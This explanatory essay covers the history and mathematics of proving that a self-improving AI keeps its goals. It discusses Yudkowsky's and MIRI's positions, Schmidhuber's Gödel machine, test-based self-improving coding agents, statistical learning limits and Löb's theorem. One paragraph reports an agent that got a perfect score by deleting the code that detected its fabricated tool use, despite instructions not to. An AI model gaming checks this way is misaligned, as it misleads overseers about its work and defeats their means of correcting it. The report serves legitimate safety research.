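# Proving that a self-improving AI keeps friendly goals, and whether machine-made proofs of it can be trusted

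## What does it mean to prove an AI friendly?

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that benefits people without harming them, and continues to do so however capable it becomes. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, who set out the idea in 2001 at the Singularity Institute, a small research non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own program repeatedly. A mistake in any rewrite could change the AI's goals, and by then nobody might be able to correct it. He concluded that the AI would have to prove certain things mathematically before each rewrite. People came to call the aim "provably friendly AI", a phrase that has caused much confusion about what such a proof would establish.

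### The terms

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described friendliness as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans. He did not require the AI to copy human feelings of friendship. Which actions count as friendly can depend on the facts. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over whether to drive on the left or the right, though both want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side actually has fewer accidents. An AI is friendly, then, if its goals and the actions they lead to are good for people.

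An AI's goal system determines which outcomes it acts to bring about. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and the cooling at 74, which steers the room towards 73. An AI with good goals can still act badly if its beliefs are false. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

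Self-modification is a change an AI makes to its own program. Suppose the thermostat can replace its control program with a cleverer one that reads the weather forecast. It is convenient to treat the new program as a separate agent, a successor the old one builds, and to ask whether the successor still steers towards 73.

A specification is the exact mathematical statement that a proof is supposed to establish. For the thermostat it might be "the temperature never exceeds 74". Proving this requires both the program and a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. Let *h* be the rate at which the room warms up by itself and *c* the rate at which the cooling unit lowers the temperature, so that the temperature changes at the rate *h* − *c* while the unit runs. Assume that the room starts at 74 or below, that the unit runs whenever the temperature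 is at 74 or above, and that *h* never exceeds *c*. Then the room cannot pass 74, because it would have to warm up while the unit was running, which is impossible if *h* never exceeds *c*. In a heat wave *h* may exceed *c*. The theorem is still true, but its assumption no longer holds, so the room can get hotter than 74.

A formal proof is an argument like this one, broken into steps so small that a computer can check each against fixed rules. For example, one rule allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The computer can check the proof without understanding rooms or heat.

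The theory underlying a proof is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. For example, the axiom "*h* never exceeds *c*" is false for a house where *h* exceeds *c* on hot days. No contradiction follows from the axiom, so the theory is consistent, but it is not sound because it proves the falsehood that the room never passes 74. Every sound theory is consistent, since contradictory statements cannot both be true. An inconsistent theory is useless for safety because in standard logic a contradiction implies everything, including that any given program is friendly. Software that checks proofs is also called sound if it accepts only true statements.

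### Four links between a proof and a friendly AI

In symbols, a proof that a program P is friendly would establish something of this form:

T ⊢ ∀w ( M(w) → S(P, w) )

The theory T proves that in every world w that fits the model M, the program P acts as the specification S requires. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety guarantee in much the same way, into a world model, a specification and a verifier. It also allows weaker conclusions, such as an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates the specification. Four things have to hold before anyone can rely on the formula.

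The specification has to capture what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI never does anything that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Expressing this rule mathematically requires formal definitions of harm and causation, and they concede that neither is easy to give in general. Even for the thermostat, if S mentions only the sensor reading, a program can satisfy S by chilling the sensor and ignoring the room.

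The model has to match the machine and the world. The rule about harm has no content without an account of which actions lead to harm in which circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, errs on the side of covering too much. The proof also needs a model of the machine. seL4, a small operating-system core, has a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. Its *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted, including about 340 lines of low-level code on one family of processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

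The proof has to be valid, meaning that every step follows by the rules from axioms that do not contradict one another. The software that checked the proof must also have accepted it because it is valid, not because of a bug. The seL4 developers assume both that their logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, checked their proof correctly. They think either assumption is unlikely to fail, and they advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the hardware and the unverified code instead. That ranking of risks is reasonable for a proof that engineers built in good faith, but it may not hold for a proof written by an AI with a reason to deceive.

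An error at any one of these points, such as a wrong specification or a mistake in the proof, means the proof gives no reason to trust the machine, even if everything else is correct.

### Where the demand came from

The demand for proof grew out of Yudkowsky's reassessment of his own early AI designs. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled reconsidering in late 2002 the designs he had proposed in 1997, and realising that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have ended in disaster. He decided that the only thing that could have saved him in his earlier ignorance was the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

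In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky told one reader that knowing this would mean having a precise statement of how the builders had defined friendliness at the root. They would also have a proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI has this property in its initial state, provided that the chip's transistors behave as they should. They would have a formal theory of how the AI makes decisions about itself, including what happens when it modifies its program and what condition it tries to prove beforehand. This would not give a probability of 1 that the AI does the right thing. Yudkowsky could imagine people attempting this and surviving, but he could not imagine them surviving with anything less.

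Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the same discussion that provably safe designs would not matter much if somebody else's dangerous AI had already killed everyone. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, answered that provability was a matter of "knowing what you are doing" and not an excessively high standard. In his usage, a plan that its makers knew had a 1% chance of success would already count as "provably" safe with 1% chance. Yudkowsky approved of Nesov's reply, writing under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had wondered who was channelling him before he saw the name on it.

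People outside this circle heard the word "provably" as a promise of certainty or as a prohibition. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once held the title of research director at the Singularity Institute, was building his own AI system. Commenters told him that creating artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI with a human breadth of ability), without a proof of friendliness amounted to killing all people. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) complained that people rarely clarified what "provably" meant. He suggested it could mean that mathematical arguments imply the AI's safety, given assumptions that some responsible party believes reasonable. This is close to what Yudkowsky had written two years before, including his point about transistors. Goertzel still doubted that anyone could produce such a proof, partly because nobody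 knew how to reduce friendliness to a precise goal.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, corrected the notion of a "provably friendly" AI in the institute's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He pointed out that cryptographers call some encryption systems "provably secure" even though attackers have broken systems with that label. Similarly, he argued, no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because the specification might miss something people care about and the proof might contain an error. MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase for this reason. Muehlhauser at first found no case of Yudkowsky using it, but a reader later sent him similar phrases from 2008, including "provably correct Friendly AI".

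Muehlhauser gave up certainty but still demanded a proof. "If we prove it correct, it might work", he wrote, and without a proof it definitely would not. He considered proof necessary but not sufficient. That is a much weaker promise than the slogan suggests, but still a very strong claim, because it rules out every other way of building such a machine.

Proof does not bring certainty, but it is more reliable than informal argument over long chains of reasoning. Yudkowsky made this case on a mailing list in 2005, in a passage that MIRI reprinted with the correction. If each step of an informal argument is independently right with probability 0.999, ten steps are all right with probability 0.99, but ten thousand steps are all right with probability of only about 0.00005. Yudkowsky argued that the steps of a formal proof are not independent sources of failure, so if the axioms are consistent,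 a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. The risk of error also accumulates when an AI rewrites itself many times, and he hoped that proofs would protect it in the same way. He compared this to processor designs, which no known algorithm could prove correct unaided, but which people and machines could prove correct together, with people choosing the intermediate results and the machine verifying them.

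### Preserving good intent or creating it

In Yudkowsky's scheme, the proofs are meant to preserve the programmers' good intentions while the AI is built and through all its later changes, perhaps a billion of them. The scheme assumes that the programmers have good intentions, and the proofs do not create friendliness if they don't. Yudkowsky explained this in a 2010 comment on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano's proposal to have a confined, untrusted AI design a friendly one. He was correcting another misunderstanding. People hear the word "prove", he wrote, and suppose that somebody distrusts the programmers or has a psychological need for certainty.

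The two tasks call for different theorems. If A₀ is the AI that people build and A₁, A₂ and so on are its successors, a proof that preserves intent establishes a relation between neighbours:

Goals(Aₙ₊₁) = Goals(Aₙ)

This statement doesn't mention people or what is good for them. It could also hold for a machine whose goals were terrible from the start, and the proof would be just as useful to that machine. To conclude from preserved goals that an AI is friendly, we need the separate premise that the goals of A₀ are good, which depends on the care and understanding of the people who wrote them.

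A proof that certifies friendliness from scratch would have to establish Good(A) for a finished program A of unknown origin. Yudkowsky wrote that the techniques he had in mind would not work for an AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence, and that such a case would need considerably stronger ones. It would need them because there is no trusted ancestor to compare the program with, so the specification alone has to fully define "good".

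Muehlhauser understood the programme similarly. He thought that if Yudkowsky had ever spoken of "provably friendly" AI, Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. He added that MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AGI, and that perhaps only the top layer of control, which directs the rest, would have a design simple enough for proof.

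### Where the authors of the demand stand now

Yudkowsky no longer requires any of this. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first published in 2022, he wrote that the difficulty he saw in alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) had nothing to do with "provable" alignment or absolute certainty. He would accept a powerful and useful AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer cared what method produced it. His position on certainty agrees with what he wrote in 2008, but at that time only the route through proof looked survivable to him.

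In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think a proof that an artificial superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof about the real world depends on a picture of the world that may be wrong. Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. According to the circuit diagram, a program cannot change a memory cell it has no permission to write to, but on a real chip it can change the cells on either side so rapidly that the electrical disturbance alters the one between them. They also compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, where nobody would stop to discuss the seat belts, and say the dispute was never over a small leftover risk that a proof might remove.

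Here they reject a proof about how an AI will behave in the world, which is more than Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had ever meant. They leave open whether proofs about an AI's internal structure would still be worth having. Their institute, MIRI, has turned to politics and writes about an international agreement to prohibit the development of superintelligence (MIRI, 2026).

Others have since strengthened this demand. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro call mathematical proof "humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs". In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would require even inscrutable AI systems to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. People could then check these proofs on cheap, reliable hardware, whatever the AI's own goals were. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a division of labour for ordinary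 software in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker examines the proof. Nobody then has to assume that the AI has good intentions.

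## How could a self-improving machine use proofs to keep its goals?

An AI that rewrites itself repeatedly has to come through every rewrite with its goals intact, so a small risk per rewrite can become a large risk overall. Suppose each rewrite has a chance *p* of corrupting the goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals survive *N* rewrites is then

(1 − p)^N

Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that rewrites itself a billion times. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the machine's goals, the goals have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. To keep the total risk below 1%, the chance per rewrite has to be about one in a hundred billion. Testing cannot realistically establish a figure that low. An engineer would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a single rewrite was safe enough, and would need new trials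 for the next rewrite.

### How proof changes the arithmetic

In the 2005 message that MIRI reprinted, Yudkowsky answered that errors in a formal proof do not accumulate in this way if the axioms are consistent.

Yudkowsky's model was processor design. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer trying a billion pairs per second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. Engineers can instead choose lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. One lemma might be that a small component adds two binary digits correctly, and another that a chain of these components adds numbers of any length. A computer checks the proof of each lemma and then the proof that the lemmas together imply the whole multiplier is correct. Yudkowsky hoped that a self-improving AI could do all of this for its own rewrites, once it was at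 least as good at deductive reasoning as a human mathematician. He conceded that this might be as hard as building an AI in the first place, but the plan already required building one.

Proof in effect replaces a billion separate risks with one shared risk. Let *a* be the chance that something all the proofs rely on is wrong, such as an axiom or the design of the checker. Let *q* be the chance of a separate accident in any one rewrite, such as a memory error while the checker is running. If either kind of fault ruins the goals, they survive with probability

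(1 − a)(1 − q)^N

If *q* were zero, the total risk would be *a*, however many times the AI rewrote itself. On a real computer *q* is not zero, and for a billion rewrites it has to be about as small as *p* had to be before. Consistent axioms are not enough to make *a* small. The thermostat's axiom that the room never warms faster than the unit can cool it was consistent but false on hot days, and every rewrite justified by it would share the mistake.

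The case for proof also assumes that the risks of unproved rewrites are independent and do not shrink. If the chance of failure fell tenfold with each rewrite, from 1% to 0.1% and so on, the total risk would never exceed about 1.1%. The failures could also depend on one another in a way that limits the total risk. Suppose that a number *X* between 0 and 1 measures how well the AI has kept its goals, and that 0 means irreversible catastrophe. If no rewrite lowers the expected value of *X*, an AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, because *X* cannot average 0.99 if it is 0 in more than 1% of cases. This needs no formal proof for each rewrite, but nobody knows how to define such an *X* for an AI's goals or how to keep its expected value from falling. The arithmetic shows that a self-improving AI needs some protection against accumulating errors, but it does not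 support the stronger claim, which MIRI published in 2013, that an AI without a proof definitely won't work.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a detailed design for a machine that rewrites itself only after a proof. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements about their own provability.

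The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other part searches for proofs. The designers also supply a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each state of the machine and its environment. In Schmidhuber's main example, *u* is the total reward the machine can expect from the present time *t* until the end of its life at time *T*:

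u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here *r* is a number that the machine receives as an input at each moment, and E stands for the expected value.

The proof searcher needs axioms about everything that affects *u*. Some describe the hardware, for instance that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one in each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere. Others describe the costs and rewards, what the designers know about the environment, the laws of arithmetic and probability, and *u* itself. The axioms also specify the machine's initial memory, including the program that contains them. This self-reference is possible because a program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs can print their own text.

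The searcher then runs many small programs that try to write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to theorems already in the proof, or recording the current contents of part of the machine's memory, so they cannot add an invalid step. Shorter programs receive more of the running time. If some program would find the required proofs quickly, the searcher takes longer only by a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous, such as 10^100 for a program of 100 instructions, each drawn from a set of ten.

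The search ends when the machine has a candidate program and a proof of this "target theorem" about it:

u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The machine checks that *t₁* has not yet passed, waits until then, and hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite all the old software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality stops the machine from accepting the first small improvement it finds. If the machine doesn't switch, the search goes on, so the value of not switching includes any better program the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 130. The target theorem for the first rewrite is false, since 110 is less than 130, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite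 the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that it has a higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The machine can sometimes prove this without calculating the utilities. For example, if a rewrite makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to carry out, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile.

### What the Gödel machine guarantees

The design allows the machine to change its utility function, but only after it proves that the change is better according to the current one. Schmidhuber considered whether a machine might give itself a bogus utility function that would soon yield huge rewards. The machine would reject this change because it would still judge the results by its old function. This proof requirement differs slightly from the condition Goals(Aₙ₊₁) = Goals(Aₙ), since a successor may have different goals as long as creating it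 provably serves the old ones better.

For the same reason, the target theorem has to account for all the rewrites the successor will later make. Schmidhuber argued that any proof of the theorem does this automatically. But the successor will act on proofs that its predecessor has not seen, and logic limits how far a machine can trust its own future proofs.

The guarantee holds for any utility function that someone can write down formally. If *u* rewards something harmful, the machine will preserve and pursue that too. Schmidhuber gives a harmless example. If the most rewarding behaviour in an environment is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to repeat the action faster. Writing a *u* that represents what is good for people is a separate and difficult problem.

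Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. For the rewrites to be good in the real world, the axioms about the hardware and the environment must also be true. Schmidhuber noted that physical hardware makes errors, and suggested that a realistic Gödel machine would prove only that statements hold with some probability. Such proofs would account for hardware errors, but every rewrite would again carry the risk *q*.

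The machine may also never rewrite itself. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and the machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove, or cannot prove with the time and memory it has. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, because he thought that people would do no better where no such proof exists. His argument is hard to accept as it stands, because people routinely improve software by trying out changes without proving that they are useful.

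### Tests instead of proofs

The self-improving systems that people have built work by trial too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine wasn't feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known system since then has dropped the proof requirement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. Even a new testing tool, for instance, can confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different setup.

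Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. The archive starts with a single simple agent. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, which produces a child. The child takes a coding test and enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

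Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The original agent solved 20% of them, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50%. In a separate run, the success rate on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. They also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the search had not used, raising the success rate on SWE-bench tasks from 19% to 59.5%.

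Two comparisons suggest why it worked. When the original agent made all the modifications, the gains soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest version instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that every rewrite must immediately raise the score would have rejected both, and the best agent would not have descended from them.

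These gains are real but provide little evidence about goals. The system could not alter the language model, the management of the archive or the way it chose parents. The tests were also noisy. At a success rate near 50%, chance alone typically shifts a score on 60 tasks by six or seven percentage points. That hardly matters for a rise of 30 points, but a billion safe rewrites would require far greater precision.

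In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system work on a fault in which the language model falsely reported using a tool and made up the result. They detected this with markers that the software recorded whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was made up. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage without fixing the fault, because it had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Proof would not have prevented this if the utility function had been the score, because a Gödel machine could have proved that the same change would raise the score, and then made it.

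Later systems have kept the tests and improved the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from KAUST in Saudi Arabia, rates an agent by how well its descendants do as well as by its own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, anyone who knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the actual system can only approximate the ideal. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes it as an approximation. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an agent that reviews the work evolves together with the agents that write the code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) uses "comparative evolution" to improve coding agents.

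Scores have risen a good deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that solved 78.3% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% of Polyglot, but it used a newer language model, so better search does not explain the whole gain. The paper also describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the system. Hiding the evaluation makes cheating harder, but it still covers only what its designers thought to measure.

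### A guarantee about learning

Statistics offers a guarantee that lies between testing and proof. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when an AI that rewrites itself remains able to learn from examples. A learner chooses a prediction rule from a family, whose capacity is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For instance, if each rule answers yes where a polynomial of degree *d* is positive and no elsewhere, the family can label *d* + 1 points on a line in every possible way, but not *d* + 2.

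A family of rules is learnable if some number of examples is enough to find a rule that is probably almost as good as the best in the family, whatever the source of the data. Self-modification complicates this because the AI can change the family. Wang and colleagues consider every rule in every family that the AI could reach by following its rewriting policy. They prove that this collection is learnable if and only if its capacity stays below some fixed limit.

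Suppose an AI fits a polynomial to 20 examples and raises the degree whenever this improves the fit. By degree 19 it can match any labels, even random coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will get the next example right. Enough data will solve this problem if the degree is capped, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every case if the degree can rise forever.

The AI in this model makes a change only when it has a formal proof that its utility will immediately rise. Wang and colleagues show that if the utility function rewards extra capacity, and the AI can always add more without fitting the data worse, a series of such changes can destroy its ability to learn. Proving that every change is an improvement is therefore little help if the proof covers only the immediate effect on utility. This does not contradict Schmidhuber, whose utility function covers the machine's whole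 remaining life.

One proposed safeguard lets the AI accept a rewrite only under two conditions. The new rules must stay within a family of limited capacity, fixed in advance, and the error on separate validation data must fall by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is the margin for statistical error and τ is the real improvement required. With high probability, every accepted rewrite then lowers the true error rate by at least τ. This probability does not fall as rewrites accumulate, because a single statistical bound covers every rule in the family. All the rewrites therefore share the risk that this bound fails, just as proofs from common axioms share the risk that the axioms are wrong.

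But the gates could not realistically admit a billion rewrites. An error rate can fall by at most 1 in total, so ε would have to be below one in two billion. Because ε shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, that would take at least about 10^18 validation examples. The result also assumes that the examples come independently from one unchanging source, whereas an AI that acts in the world changes the data it receives. The AI must also be unable to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues say that someone has to keep the gates fixed or guard them, and that they have not fully solved the problem of protecting the guard itself.

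Even where it holds, the guarantee covers only prediction errors, not goals. A rewrite of the thermostat that reads the weather forecast could improve its predictions, move its target from 73 degrees to 90, and still pass both gates. A proof of goal preservation would have to rule out that change in every world that fits its model, while the statistical result limits only the average rate of wrong predictions, and only with high probability.

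Learning could still affect goals indirectly, because people correct AI systems by training them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if an AI can expand its capacity without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations. That is a reasonable worry, but the theorem shows only that no guarantee covers every possible source of data, not that corrections will fail to carry over. Wang and colleagues also point out that modern neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case results predict.

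## Why can't a machine prove that an equally strong successor reasons correctly?

A self-improving AI has to approve a successor before it knows exactly what the successor will do. If the AI could predict every action, it would already be as capable as the successor and would gain little by building it. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in MIRI's report *Vingean Reflection*, call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky's entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible sequences of moves, which justified the more abstract belief that it would try to win.

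An AI that relies on proofs needs an equally abstract argument: the successor will act only when it has a proof that the action serves the goal, so its actions will serve the goal. This argument assumes that whatever the successor proves is true, and a consistent theory can't prove that about a successor that reasons in the same theory.

### A parent, a successor and two registers

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models a parent agent, A1, that has a goal G and may build a successor, A0. Both agents reason in the same theory T and take an action only after proving that it will achieve G. If A1 approves a successor built like itself, and each successor can do the same, the design and its goal can continue through endless generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this tiling.

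Suppose the world contains two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. The agent earns $20 if it writes two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12. It earns nothing if it leaves the registers alone, and it loses $1,000 if it writes a wrong pair. A guess therefore makes money on average only if it has more than a 98% chance of being right.

The answer is 2 and 6. A1 could work this out, but then it would not need A0. Suppose that A1 has not solved the problem and is considering whether to build A0 to do it. Let Safe(x, y) stand for "x + y = 8 and xy = 12", and let □φ stand for "T proves φ". A1 can read A0's program and see that it writes numbers only after finding a proof that they are right. A1 can therefore prove, for all x and y:

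A0 writes x and y → □Safe(x, y)

This respects the Vingean principle, because it covers every pair at once without predicting which pair A0 will choose. But to approve A0, A1 has to prove something else:

A0 writes x and y → Safe(x, y)

To get from one to the other, A1 needs this:

□Safe(x, y) → Safe(x, y)

A1 must prove that if T proves two numbers are right, then they are right. For the numbers 1 and 1, which T easily proves are wrong, A1 can do this only by proving that T never proves them right. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that 1 and 1 are right, so A1 would have to prove, in T, that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out because it shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency.

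In this small example, A1 can instead build a successor that adds and multiplies the numbers before writing them, and T can prove that this successor is safe without assuming that its proofs are correct. That works only when a finite calculation can check the result in advance. A goal such as "the temperature never exceeds 74" covers infinitely many moments, so the successor may have only its proof to rely on.

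If A0 gives A1 a particular proof, A1 can check the steps and reach the conclusion itself. Approving a successor that will act on its own requires more. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains that the first agent has to affirm the correctness of any judgement the second might make, although it can't even affirm that its own present reasoning is sound.

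### Löb's theorem

The mathematician Martin Löb proved the general result in 1955. It concerns statements of the form □φ, which are themselves statements of arithmetic. Gödel had shown how to encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so □φ means that some number encodes a proof of φ from the axioms of T. The notation T ⊢ φ, by contrast, is a remark about T from outside, meaning that T does prove φ. Löb's theorem is:

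If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can therefore prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when T proves φ. For every other statement φ, T cannot rule out that φ is provable in T but false.

The theorem holds for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and for stronger theories of the usual kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives it from three conditions on □:

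- Condition 1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. T can confirm any proof that actually exists.
- Condition 2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If T proves both an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion.
- Condition 3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. T can prove that condition 1 holds for it.

The derivation also needs a self-referential sentence. For any φ, Gödel's methods provide a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). L is thus equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. T then proves each of these lines:

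1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by condition 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by condition 2.
5. □L → □□L, by condition 3.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. L, from line 7 and the definition of L.
9. □L, from line 8 by condition 1.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

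The assumption first appears at line 7. The earlier lines show in T that a proof of L would yield a *proof* of φ. The assumption lets T infer φ itself from a proof of φ, which makes L provable, and φ follows.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ means that T does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, it also proves ⊥, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

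Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 whether a sentence H that is provably equivalent to its own provability is provable. T proves one half of that equivalence, □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T also proves H.

Builders cannot supply the missing trust by giving the machine a theory with the axiom that everything the theory proves is true. Such a theory would satisfy the assumption of Löb's theorem for every φ, so it would prove every φ, including that 1 + 1 = 8. An agent that used it could approve any action, including the ones that lose $1,000. The Löbian obstacle is this choice between a theory that cannot prove its own proofs are reliable and one that proves everything.

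Talking about knowledge instead of proof doesn't remove the difficulty. Logics of knowledge usually include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that if the agent knows this axiom, can form self-referential sentences and satisfies conditions like Löb's, then it "knows" every statement, true or false.

### Proofs of limited length

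A real computer can search only for proofs up to some length *k*, but checking all of them in advance is impractical. For any particular *k*, T can establish that no proof within that limit leads to a falsehood such as 0 = 1, but this requires going through every candidate, and an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols. A parent that examined them all would also know everything its successor could prove, so it would no longer need the successor to find proofs.

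A short argument that covers every length at once runs into a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch published in 2019. Suppose T proves, for all large *k* together, that a statement φ about *k* is true if it has a proof of length at most *k*. Then T proves φ for all large enough *k*. The same logic that prevents a parent from trusting its successor can help two programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the theorem to a program that cooperates in a game only if it finds a proof of length at most *k* that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays a copy of itself, a short enough proof of cooperation would make both copies cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists when *k* is large, so both copies cooperate.

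### Why a stronger parent does not solve the problem

Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic is sound, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness. They could give a machine this belief as additional axioms. Let T+1 be the theory T plus, for every statement φ, an axiom stating that φ is true if T proves it. These axioms concern proofs in T, not proofs in T+1, so Löb's theorem does not apply to them. If T is sound, T+1 is sound too.

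A parent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor cannot approve another agent that reasons in T. The builders can start higher, with a parent that reasons in T+2 and can approve a successor in T+1, or even with a parent in T+3. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, traces this way of extending theories to Alan Turing, who repeatedly added the statement that the theory so far is consistent. The logician Solomon Feferman later studied the stronger kind of axiom used here. However high the parent starts, each successor must reason in a weaker theory than its parent, so a chain that starts at T+3 goes through T+2 and T+1 and ends at T.

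Adding infinitely many levels does not let the line of successors continue forever. Let T+ω contain the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on through every finite level, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals are numbers that extend counting beyond the finite numbers. A parent that reasons in T+ω can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one. If it picks T+1,000,000, only a million further steps remain. Starting at ω + 1 allows one more step before the line has to drop to a finite level. Larger ordinals allow more choices on the way down, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

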